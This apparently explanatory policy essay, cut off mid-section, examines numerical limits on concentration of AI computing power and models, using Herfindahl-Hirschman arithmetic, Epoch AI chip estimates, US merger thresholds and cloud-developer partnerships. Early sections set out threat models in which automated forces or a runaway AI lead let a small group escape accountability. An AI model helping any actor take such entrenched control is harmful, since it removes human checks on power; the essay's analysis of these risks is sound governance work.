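# Limits on the concentration of AI capability: can measurable thresholds act as firebreaks?

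## What a concentration limit is and what it is meant to prevent

A concentration limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a numerical cap, set in advance, on how much of some AI resource or capability one company, government or small group may hold, with a set consequence for exceeding it. The cap might apply to the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or to how far one developer's best system is ahead of its closest competitor's. Governments would usually impose the consequence using powers they already have. For example, a competition (antitrust) authority can block a merger, and any ministry can decline to buy from a supplier. Setting the cap early is meant to get governments to use those powers while whoever exceeds it is still accountable to someone else.

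A concentration limit is also called a firebreak, a term from wildfire control for a strip of cleared or thinned vegetation that slows a fire and gives crews a place to work. These strips seldom stop a large fire on their own, according to *Fuel Breaks and Fuel Break Systems*, a US fact sheet for land managers from the Joint Fire Science Program.

The proposal combines ideas from separate literatures and has no single founding text. The AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* argues for "bright-line" rules that apply before harm occurs, so that regulators need not rely only on antitrust cases afterwards. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recalls that New Deal officials saw antitrust as a way to discipline concentrated private power as well as to keep markets efficient. The reason for applying either idea to AI comes from a third group of writers, who study how control of the technology could escape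 the usual checks.

### How control of AI could become unaccountable

Rulers and owners have always needed other people. Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Somebody has to persuade, pay or compel each of those people, and some of them can refuse.

A recent case from South Korea shows how officers can hinder an operation by refusing orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers resisted. The army's helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul, and Kim refused three times because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the operation by 40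 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who was under orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told the troops to stop before the bridge that leads to it. By 01:02, about two and a half hours after the declaration, enough lawmakers had reached the chamber to demand an end to martial law.

Refusals only partly explain why Yoon's attempt failed. The German research institute GIGA (2025) notes that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed, that troops secured the election commission's buildings, and that civilians physically kept soldiers out of the main hall of parliament. It argues that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. But it also reports agreement among scholars that a self-coup, in which a sitting leader unlawfully seizes extra powers, succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security forces. Yoon had some of that support, but not enough. An automated clearance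 system that obeyed the president's office would have cleared the helicopters at the first request, at 22:46.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) generalises the point. Security forces can restrain a government by refusing particular orders, by overthrowing it, or by standing aside while others do. Automating those forces weakens these restraints, and AI surveillance may let a state predict and shut down protest before it builds any pressure. Anthropic gives much the same account in its written principles for its Claude models. It wants Claude to count itself among the "many hands" a power grab needs and to refuse such work, even when the request comes from Anthropic. This would restore the check that human refusal provided, though the company that trains the model would still decide whether to include it.

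The same logic applies to workers as well as soldiers. Workers can strike, and governments have a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive because they pay taxes. Hadshar argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead. Elections might continue even then. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a United States where people still vote, but biased AI systems help parties choose the candidates and a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. The extreme case depends on AI doing most or all human work. If AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview, Hadshar said, the result would be moderate concentration of a kind that has occurred before.

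Automation explains why a powerful actor might stop needing other people, but not why there would be only one such actor, or a few. The usual argument is that a small head start in AI research may grow into a large one, because a developer whose systems can improve AI gets better systems, which then improve AI faster. Researchers call the rapid version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a state could use one to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. The paper also says that checks on power may survive if capabilities spread to others.

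Whether a capability spreads probably depends on the capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes two cases. For some tasks, a certain level of performance is enough, and more adds little. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer on a fixed budget eventually reaches that level too, and a richer rival's lead is temporary. For other tasks, more performance is always worth having, so a developer that can keep increasing its spending on computing power can stay ahead permanently. The paper doesn't claim that every dangerous capability falls under the first case.

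*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a leading country or company could use even a temporary advantage to seize sources of power that nobody has yet exploited and make its dominance permanent. This is the most speculative step in the argument. Hadshar lists several ways it could fail: the feedback from AI research may be weak, important abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it.

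### Extreme power concentration, and where a limit would act

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give these worries a definition. They call power concentration extreme when AI allows one actor or a small group to gain enough power, of whatever kind, to disempower most people severely, and when the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it. The definition has three components, and a case must meet all of them:

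1. AI enables an actor to acquire power.
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched.

A very rich AI company meets the first at most. A dictatorship that falls after ten years fails the third.

A concentration limit acts on the first component. Stead and Hobbs describe three routes to acquiring power, and a limit would address some better than others. One route is unequal access to hardware, which a ceiling on any company's share of computing power would address directly. By their figures, three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Another route is unequal access to the best models. A limit here would have to measure capability itself, and it would do nothing about an actor who steals or commandeers somebody else's system overnight. The third route, which counting chips or models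 would not detect, combines AI with another kind of advantage, as when a government adds widely available AI to its existing police and intelligence services.

A limit also gives some indirect protection against entrenchment, because keeping several strong developers in existence preserves challengers to the leader. Rival companies and countries have often forced changes of leadership, and a self-reinforcing AI lead could end such challenges, a danger that Stead and Hobbs call entrenched superiority. But their list of entrenching mechanisms also includes human redundancy, in which people lose the leverage they get from their labour and military service. A limit is of little use against this, because ten equally matched AI companies could replace as many workers and soldiers as one could. A concentration limit therefore addresses only one of the two dangers in the previous section, the runaway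 lead, and automation would need a different remedy.

### Concentration is not the same as unaccountability

Concentration is how much one actor holds, while accountability is the ability of others to learn what a power-holder does, demand reasons, and correct or remove it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

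South Korea's presidency is an example of concentrated power that others could still check. According to GIGA, the constitution concentrates authority in the president and gives the legislature relatively little oversight of defence. Yet parliament voted down President Yoon's martial law and then impeached him. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected his arguments and removed him from office by eight votes to none (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Just Security reports that he was criminally convicted in February 2026.

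In the reverse case, a town benefits office with a negligible share of AI capability might let an ordinary scoring program decide claims, while recording no reasons and hearing no appeals. The people it turned away would have nobody to ask. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems across political regimes, found that features that help erode accountability, including overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, occur in democracies as well as autocracies and don't require advanced AI.

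Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, similarly argues that concentration alone does not violate human rights in the European Union. In Marciniak's account, the risk is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. A concentration limit addresses the second condition, but it could still leave a market with five providers whose decisions are all opaque and subject to no review.

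Even if accountability is what matters, there are two reasons to limit concentration. First, a regulator can count chips or market shares, but has no comparable way to measure whether a company would obey a court order that it had the means to defy. Second, limits need to be in place before accountability fails. Hadshar argues that existing checks and balances developed among actors with much more even capabilities, and that a large enough gap could undermine them. By the time a court discovers that it can't enforce its judgement, it is too late for an easy remedy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a fair standard for this kind of claim by requiring anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated AI to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe either, since somebody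 then has to monitor and govern many more holders.

### The five parts of a limit

Any concentration limit needs five parts. The table sets them out next to an invented rule, which no country has adopted.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | What the state counts | A company's share of the country's AI computing capacity |
| Threshold | The value at which a consequence follows | 25 percent |
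| Lever | The power the state then uses | It blocks acquisitions that take a company past the threshold, and signs no new government contracts with a company above it |
| Decision-maker | Who finds that a company has crossed, and acts | The competition authority |
| Waiver | Who may set the consequence aside, and how | The industry minister, for a year at a time, with published reasons |

A hypothetical example shows a weakness in such a rule. Suppose a country has computing capacity equivalent to 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a company owns 900,000 of these H100-equivalents, or 22.5 percent. It offers to buy a rival with 200,000, which would raise its share to 27.5 percent, so the authority blocks the purchase. The company then builds a new data centre with the same capacity. It now has 1.1 million out of 4.2 million, about 26 percent, but there is no acquisition to block. The rule can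 then restrain the company only through government purchasing, and only if the company cares about government contracts. The threshold is therefore a cap, meaning a limit that a company may not exceed, on growth through acquisitions, but it only discourages growth through construction.

"Control" is harder to define. Data-centre owners rent capacity to AI developers, so a count based on ownership would miss a developer that owns no chips but rents 600,000 from each of two owners, which is 30 percent of the original 4 million. Counting models instead of chips can miss concentrated ownership because, as Marciniak observes, several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

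Competition authorities often measure a whole market instead of one company, and their standard tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25 percent each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. A single firm with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000, the maximum, and a market of many tiny firms gives a value near zero. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. If two of the four equal firms merge, the shares become 50, 25 and 25, and the index rises to 3,750. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250. US agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A market of equal firms needs at least six to stay below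 that threshold.

The HHI can give almost the same score to a market with a dominant actor and a market without one. A market with one firm at 50 percent and fifty firms at 1 percent each scores 2,550, while a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. A rule about what one actor may hold must therefore be based on that actor's own share. The HHI is better suited to judging how a merger affects a market.

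The arithmetic does not determine where a threshold should go. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges this in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, noting that there is something arbitrary about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66, but it still considers thresholds useful and necessary in AI law. The comparison is imperfect because traffic engineers have long experience of what happens at 65, while nobody has comparable experience of a company with 25 percent of a country's AI computing capacity.

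A limit can be undone by whoever makes the decisions or can grant a waiver. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, two AI companies want to merge and would together control 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI systems. The president proposes to block the merger, but the proposal fails after a government council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead. The council's AI runs on one of the merging companies' systems. A limit set beforehand would have blocked the merger by default, but whoever could waive it would have received the same forecasts.

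The invented rule does not limit the state. A minister can suspend the threshold for a favoured company, and no threshold applies to the government's own computing capacity. Hadshar raised this problem with Qureshi, saying that government oversight of AI companies may make a seizure of power by a company less likely and one by officials more likely. A rule that guarded against both would need a decision-maker independent of companies and officials, with computing records that neither group could withhold.

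## How concentrated AI is today: computing power, cloud services and models

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone owned roughly 25 percent, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rented abroad.

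The case for a concentration limit looks strong on some measures of AI and weaker on others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models, own hardly any chips, and some measures of the market for models show a dozen suppliers with no clear leader. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for AI ranges from a few hundred to the maximum of 10,000, depending on what one counts. Anyone who writes a limit has to choose a measure first, and that choice largely determines who is over the limit.

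### Who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from chip makers' sales. Nvidia, the largest chip maker, has told investors that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using outside analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. After this comparison, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales from about 11 to about 13 percent. At 11 percent, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when that spending was growing fast, which seemed implausible. The evidence on Oracle is thinner, with a single analyst estimate for 2024. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to allocate, because Epoch AI assigns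 them to the company that designed them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by converting each one into H100-equivalents, based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Actual performance varies with the task, so the unit is only a rough guide to what a group of chips can do.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's fleet at 4.98 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 4.25 to 5.85 million, and Meta's at 2.31 million, with a range of 1.87 to 2.84 million. If every other owner's figure is right, Google's share of the world total is between 22 and 28 percent. If the invented rule in the previous section, with its 25 percent threshold, applied worldwide, a regulator using these estimates could not tell whether Google had crossed it. Epoch AI's own newsletter puts the five companies' combined share at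 "about two-thirds" instead of 71 percent. A legal limit would need to require owners to report their chips, with penalties for failing to comply.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, two-thirds of today's capacity is newer than the data.

### The index for computing power

The ownership figures are good enough to calculate the HHI for computing power. Google had 5 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, taken here as 3.4 million, and Oracle had just over 1 million, taken as 1.05 million.

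| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.25% | 28 |
| All five | 14.2 | 71% | about 1,220 |

Five companies can own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power while the market's concentration score remains well below 1,800, the US threshold for "highly concentrated".

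The index depends on who owns the other 29 percent. If thousands of small owners share it, it adds almost nothing. If none of the remaining owners is larger than Oracle, it adds at most about 145 points, for a total near 1,370. To raise the index to 1,800, a single unlisted owner would need 24 percent of the world's capacity, almost as much as Google. Errors in the estimates don't change the index much either. With Google at the top of its range and the others unchanged, the five companies contribute about 1,340.

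The calculation also treats the whole world as one market and counts every chip sold, including those not yet installed. A national regulator would get a different result, and might lack the data to calculate it, because Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without tracking where most of them are.

If Microsoft bought Amazon, the merged company would own 29.5 percent of the world's AI computing power, more than Google. The index would rise by 2 × 17 × 12.5, or 425 points, to about 1,650, still below the 1,800 threshold for a "highly concentrated" market. The merged company would therefore exceed a 25 percent limit on what one actor may hold, but the market would stay within a limit on the index at 1,800.

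Counting by country instead of by company reverses the result. All five hyperscalers are American, so the United States has at least 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. That gives an index of at least 5,041 (71²), about four times the company figure of 1,220. Both figures are correct, but the company figure bears on whether one company could dominate the others, and the country figure on whether one government could gain control of most of that computing power by giving orders to five companies under its jurisdiction.

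### Who uses the chips

OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading US developers could use at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI comes first with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab with about 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with 0.6 million.

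OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company has disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates which Nvidia chips that power would have supported, based on what Nvidia was selling in each period and how much power each server needs. This gives a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The result is 1.64 million, which is within that range.

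The other estimates are less certain. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips among the lab, outside cloud customers and products such as advertising. Its range for DeepMind, 1 to 2.5 million, is so wide that DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI uses 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI computing power, and that all five developers together probably use less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and many other uses. These shares exclude chips that were sold but not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation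 takes weeks or months.

A 25 percent limit on ownership would therefore apply to Google, or very nearly, while a 25 percent limit on use would apply to none of these developers. Counting ownership also misses some large transfers. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That capacity, about a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, moved from one frontier developer to another without any change of ownership.

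Ownership and use of chips both matter for accountability. The company using the chips decides what they do, and the company that owns them can restrain the user by refusing to keep renting them out. A limit could count a rented chip towards both companies. Double counting would be an error in a market index, where shares must add up to 100 percent, but it does no harm in a rule about how much one actor may hold.

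"Use" needs a definition too. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and counting this capacity could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Epoch AI leaves it out because OpenAI did not pay for it, but includes the equivalent for Anthropic, which did pay. This is reasonable for a dataset, but if a legal limit followed the same rule, a developer could lower its count by rewriting its contracts.

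A limit on use might also start to constrain companies fairly soon. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. At those rates, a company that starts out using 12.5 percent of the world's computing power would pass 25 percent in about two and a half years. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together, in which they use about 80 percent of the world's capacity within five years. It calls the illustration naïve and says that growth at this rate would soon require an enormous increase in chip production.

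The usage figures also show that measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. The five developers contribute only about 325 points to an HHI if the market is all 16 million running H100-equivalents, but they score about 2,220 if they are treated as the whole market for frontier computing power. The same chips therefore look unconcentrated under the first definition and highly concentrated under the second.

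### Why studies of the same industry disagree

Three studies calculate the HHI for parts of the AI industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, covers the supply chain from minerals to models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studies the market for inference, the sale of answers from trained models. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, use public documents to map relationships between organisations. The table lists their results beside those calculated above from Epoch AI's data.

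| What the study counts | Who counts as one actor | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 | Company | at least 1,220 | Epoch AI data |
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 | Owner's home country | at least 5,041 | Epoch AI data |
| Computing power used, end of 2025 | Five US developers, no others counted | 2,220 | Epoch AI data |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | Developer | about 490 | Akimitsu |
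| Frontier models released, January to July 2026 | Developer's country | 5,539 | Akimitsu |
| Model usage on one platform, July 2026 | Provider | 1,149 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services sold, 2025 | Company | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Inference services, early 2026 | Company | 2,086 | Du |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | Company | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Documented business relationships, 2022 to 2026 | Company | 200 | Cen and colleagues |

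The score of 490 is low because each of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample counts once, regardless of how many people use it. A company gains share by releasing many models, so the score reflects how many organisations can build a frontier model but is a poor measure of who has power.

Akimitsu measures usage with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many suppliers. The largest provider there had 19 percent of usage in July 2026, and Chinese models that anyone can download had about 66 percent. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI serves about a billion users, according to Epoch AI. The score of 1,149, which Akimitsu calls a snapshot of a single platform, therefore probably understates concentration in the wider market, perhaps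 by a lot.

Du reports that OpenAI's share of inference services fell from 65 to 34 percent over three years, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent. The concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. This is the best evidence of the three that competition has grown, but Du's discussion of concentration doesn't explain where the market shares come from, and the listed data sources cover prices and the characteristics of models.

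Du describes the 2026 market, which scores 2,086, as "moderately concentrated". That was correct under the 2010 US merger guidelines, which set the moderate band at 1,500 to 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered the upper line to 1,800, so every score in Du's series now counts as highly concentrated. Depending on which guidelines are used, the market either left the highly concentrated range in early 2025 or has never left it. Whoever can revise a limit's threshold therefore has as much influence as whoever does the measuring.

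Cen and colleagues report that concentration is rising. They ran searches on 36 large model developers, used a language model to extract relationships between companies from more than 13,000 documents, and treated each company's share of those relationships as its market share. Supplying a chip, investing and announcing a partnership all count the same. The overall HHI is 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 10,000 (0.020 on a scale of 0 to 1), with higher scores for computing hardware (540) and models (360). The researchers note that weighting companies by revenue would probably give higher figures.

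Their evidence for the rise is mixed. Two of their measures have gone up since late 2023: the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality among all the companies in the network, and the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies. The third, which they also present as rising, is 1 divided by the HHI, so an increase means that the HHI, and therefore concentration, is falling.

Both trends can be real at once. Suppose ten companies each have 10 percent of a market, for an HHI of 1,000. Two hundred tiny companies then enter and take 0.1 percent each, leaving the original ten with 8 percent each. The HHI falls to 642 because every large company has lost share. But inequality rises sharply, with the top tenth of companies now holding about 81 percent of the market, up from 10 percent. Something like this may have happened in AI, where thousands of small firms have joined the network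 around a few large ones. The HHI is more relevant to a limit on the power of one actor, because many new start-ups can raise inequality without making Google any stronger.

The ranking also changes when cloud services are measured instead of chips. Amazon sells the most cloud services but is only the third-largest owner of AI chips. Meta owns about 11 percent of the chips but sells no cloud services, so it doesn't appear in the cloud figures. The three largest cloud companies had 63 percent of the market in 2025, according to the figures Akimitsu uses, and 67 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Both figures come from Synergy Research Group. If the annual and quarterly figures are comparable, the index has risen too, because three companies with a combined 67 percent contribute at least 1,496 points however they divide it. Stead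 and Hobbs's statement that three companies control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity fits cloud spending much better than chip ownership, since Epoch AI estimates that the three largest owners have about 55 percent of the chips.

Further up the supply chain, the industry is concentrated by nearly every measure. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry, and that antitrust law can't reach the rest because it is under foreign or state control.

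Akimitsu is right about the numbers, but high concentration among upstream suppliers gives them the power to deny AI to others, not a leading model of their own. TSMC could stop the supply of AI chips, and the governments with influence over TSMC could try to make it do so. A percentage cap is a poor tool against this power, because TSMC and ASML are already far above any threshold a legislator would pick, and nobody could take over their work at short notice. More capacity elsewhere would help, and Akimitsu looks to industrial policy to provide it.

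### Where one market ends and another begins

A regulator who wanted to cap a developer's share of the market for AI models would first have to define that market. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, reviews the available data: turnover, the number of tokens (word fragments) that models process, downloads and web traffic. People use models in so many ways that it is hard to find data that cover the whole market in comparable units. For example, developers' turnover leaves out companies that download a free model and run it on their own computers, and download counts leave out chatbot subscribers.

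Thomas argues that when market shares can't be measured properly, the usual steps of defining a market, calculating shares and judging market power merge into one broad assessment of competition. That may be a sensible way to decide an antitrust case, but it is awkward for a concentration limit, which is supposed to take effect without such an assessment. Computing power is easier to measure than models because chips are physical objects that are bought and sold.

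Even an accurate market share can mislead, because shares can change quickly. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, points out that they can shift abruptly when services are free or cheap, switching is easy and people use several at once. The paper cites the rapid growth of Grok and DeepSeek. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *New Measures of Competition in the Digital Economy*, add that digital products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's.

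Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analysed card payments by 174 million US consumers. Only 20 to 45 percent of the people who paid for a given AI service were still paying for it a year later, and switching increased around the release of major new models. They conclude that growing competition will hold prices down unless one company's models become substantially better than the others'.

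A firebreak is meant for that exception. A developer with a large enough lead might keep its customers, or might not need them. The card payments are also limited evidence about other buyers, because nearly all the subscribers paid $30 a month or less, and cancelling a $20 subscription is much easier than replacing a model on which a ministry has built its systems. Measures of sales, usage and downloads also exclude unreleased models.

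### Several indices instead of one

Since every single number leaves something out, a regulator could watch several. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard with six indices:

- market power
- entry and scaling, or whether new companies can start up and grow
- innovation
- market mobility, or how much the ranking of companies changes
- switching by customers
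- access to strategic inputs

The weights on the indices would differ between technologies and change over time.

A dashboard would show things that market shares miss. For example, a chatbot company might have a small market share and customers who leave easily, but control the chips its competitors need. The index for strategic inputs would show this early, perhaps before it affected sales.

Flexible weights are a problem when a legal consequence depends on the total score. Suppose the limit is 60, and a hypothetical company scores 80 out of 100 for control of inputs and 20 for locking in its customers. With equal weights, its total is 50 and it passes. If inputs count for four-fifths of the total, it scores 68 and fails. The official who sets the weights therefore decides the outcome, and the company will lobby that official before the weights are set.

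A legislature could fix the weights in advance, but they would become outdated as the technology changed, which Aoki's changing weights are meant to prevent. Separate thresholds, such as 25 percent of computing power or 40 percent of cloud revenue, would need no weights, and crossing either one would be enough to start a review. Companies would cross a threshold more often under such a rule, sometimes for harmless reasons. That is tolerable if crossing one only opens an investigation, but much less so if it automatically stops a company from building.

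## US and UK merger thresholds and the AI partnerships

In merger law, crossing a threshold usually leads to scrutiny but does not by itself stop a deal. American and British authorities have used such thresholds for decades, so anyone designing a limit on AI can learn from their experience. Yet neither country's authorities treated the largest AI partnerships as mergers. By January 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested more than $20 billion in the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

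### How the US thresholds work

The FTC and the Department of Justice share the job of reviewing mergers. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger between competitors is illegal in either of two cases, which PYMNTS's *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines* sets out:

- The market's HHI ends up above 1,800, and the merger raises it by more than 100 points.
- The merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market, and the merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points.

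An agency first defines the market and estimates each firm's share of it. Then it compares the index before and after the merger. Merging firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent adds 2ab points, so the increase passes 100 when *a* times *b* is more than 50. Merging two firms with 7 percent each adds 98 points, just under the threshold. In an example from the National Law Review, a firm with 30 percent buys a rival with 2 percent. This adds 120 points and gives the merged firm 32 percent, so the agencies presume harm however fragmented the rest of the market is.

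If the rival had only 1.5 percent, the increase would be 90 points and the presumption would not apply. The same buyer could then make two more purchases of that size, adding 94.5 and 99 points, and reach 34.5 percent without triggering the presumption. The 2023 guidelines partly address this by letting the agencies consider a buyer's earlier acquisitions.

For AI, much depends on how the market is defined. If the market is all the world's AI chips, even Microsoft buying Amazon would trigger neither presumption, because the merged company would hold just under 30 percent of them. An agency would probably argue for a narrower market, such as cloud services, and the companies for a wider one.

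The thresholds come more from precedent than from measurement. The 2010 guidelines set the index thresholds at 2,500 and 200 points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the 2023 version returned to the 1992 levels. The 30 percent threshold comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision, but the bank merger in that case raised the index by roughly 600 points, so the case offers little evidence about mergers that raise it by 100. The agencies say the lower thresholds better reflect the law and the risk of harm, but they published no data showing that harm starts at those levels.

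When a merger crosses a threshold, the companies have to rebut the presumption that it would harm competition. They can do this with documents or economic evidence that the harm would be slight, for instance because new competitors could enter easily. If they don't persuade the agency, it has to persuade a judge to block the merger, and the guidelines don't bind the judge. When the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons tried to merge, their economic expert called the new thresholds "unreasonably low" and used the 2010 ones instead. The court disagreed (Wohlleben 2025, *The Structural Presumption*).

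In February 2025, after the change of president, the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, told staff that the guidelines remained in effect. Courts had cited them repeatedly by October, but the law firm Covington (2025) found that nearly all the opinions cited them for principles already in earlier guidelines. The agencies can revise their merger guidelines without new legislation, and have done so at least six times since 1968.

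The agencies can let a merger through without a formal waiver by declining to sue. A recent Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. White House influence over that choice is a serious weakness in a limit meant to restrain governments as well as companies.

### Deals that leave the index unchanged

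A deal that leaves two firms formally separate doesn't change the index, because their market shares are still counted separately. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind had about 26 percent of the computing power available to five leading US developers at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had about 19.5 percent. If Google bought Anthropic, the index for this narrow market would rise by about 1,000 points, ten times the trigger. Google instead owns a minority stake in Anthropic and rents it chips, which adds nothing to the index.

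US merger law covers purchases of part of a company's shares, so an agency could still challenge a deal like this. It would probably have to prove harm from the details of the contracts, without a presumption.

In the three largest partnerships, the developer took the cloud company's money and promised to spend much of it on that company's cloud. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study, compiles the publicly reported sums:

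| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. FTC staff call this circular spending and say it limits how much the investor can lose. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

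Exclusive hosting can tie a developer to an investor more tightly than shares do. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud 17 months later, and moving away might have taken as long. Amazon and Google design chips that customers can use only through their clouds, so a developer that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite some of it to switch to another cloud.

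A company can also hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology, leaving the start-up in existence. In 2024 the chief executives of Inflection, Character.ai and Adept moved to Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively under such deals. Merger law can still apply to them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because it saw no realistic threat to competition.

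### What the cloud companies obtained besides shares

The FTC ordered all five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents, and they supplied these until September 2024. Its staff had to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership a given term comes from.

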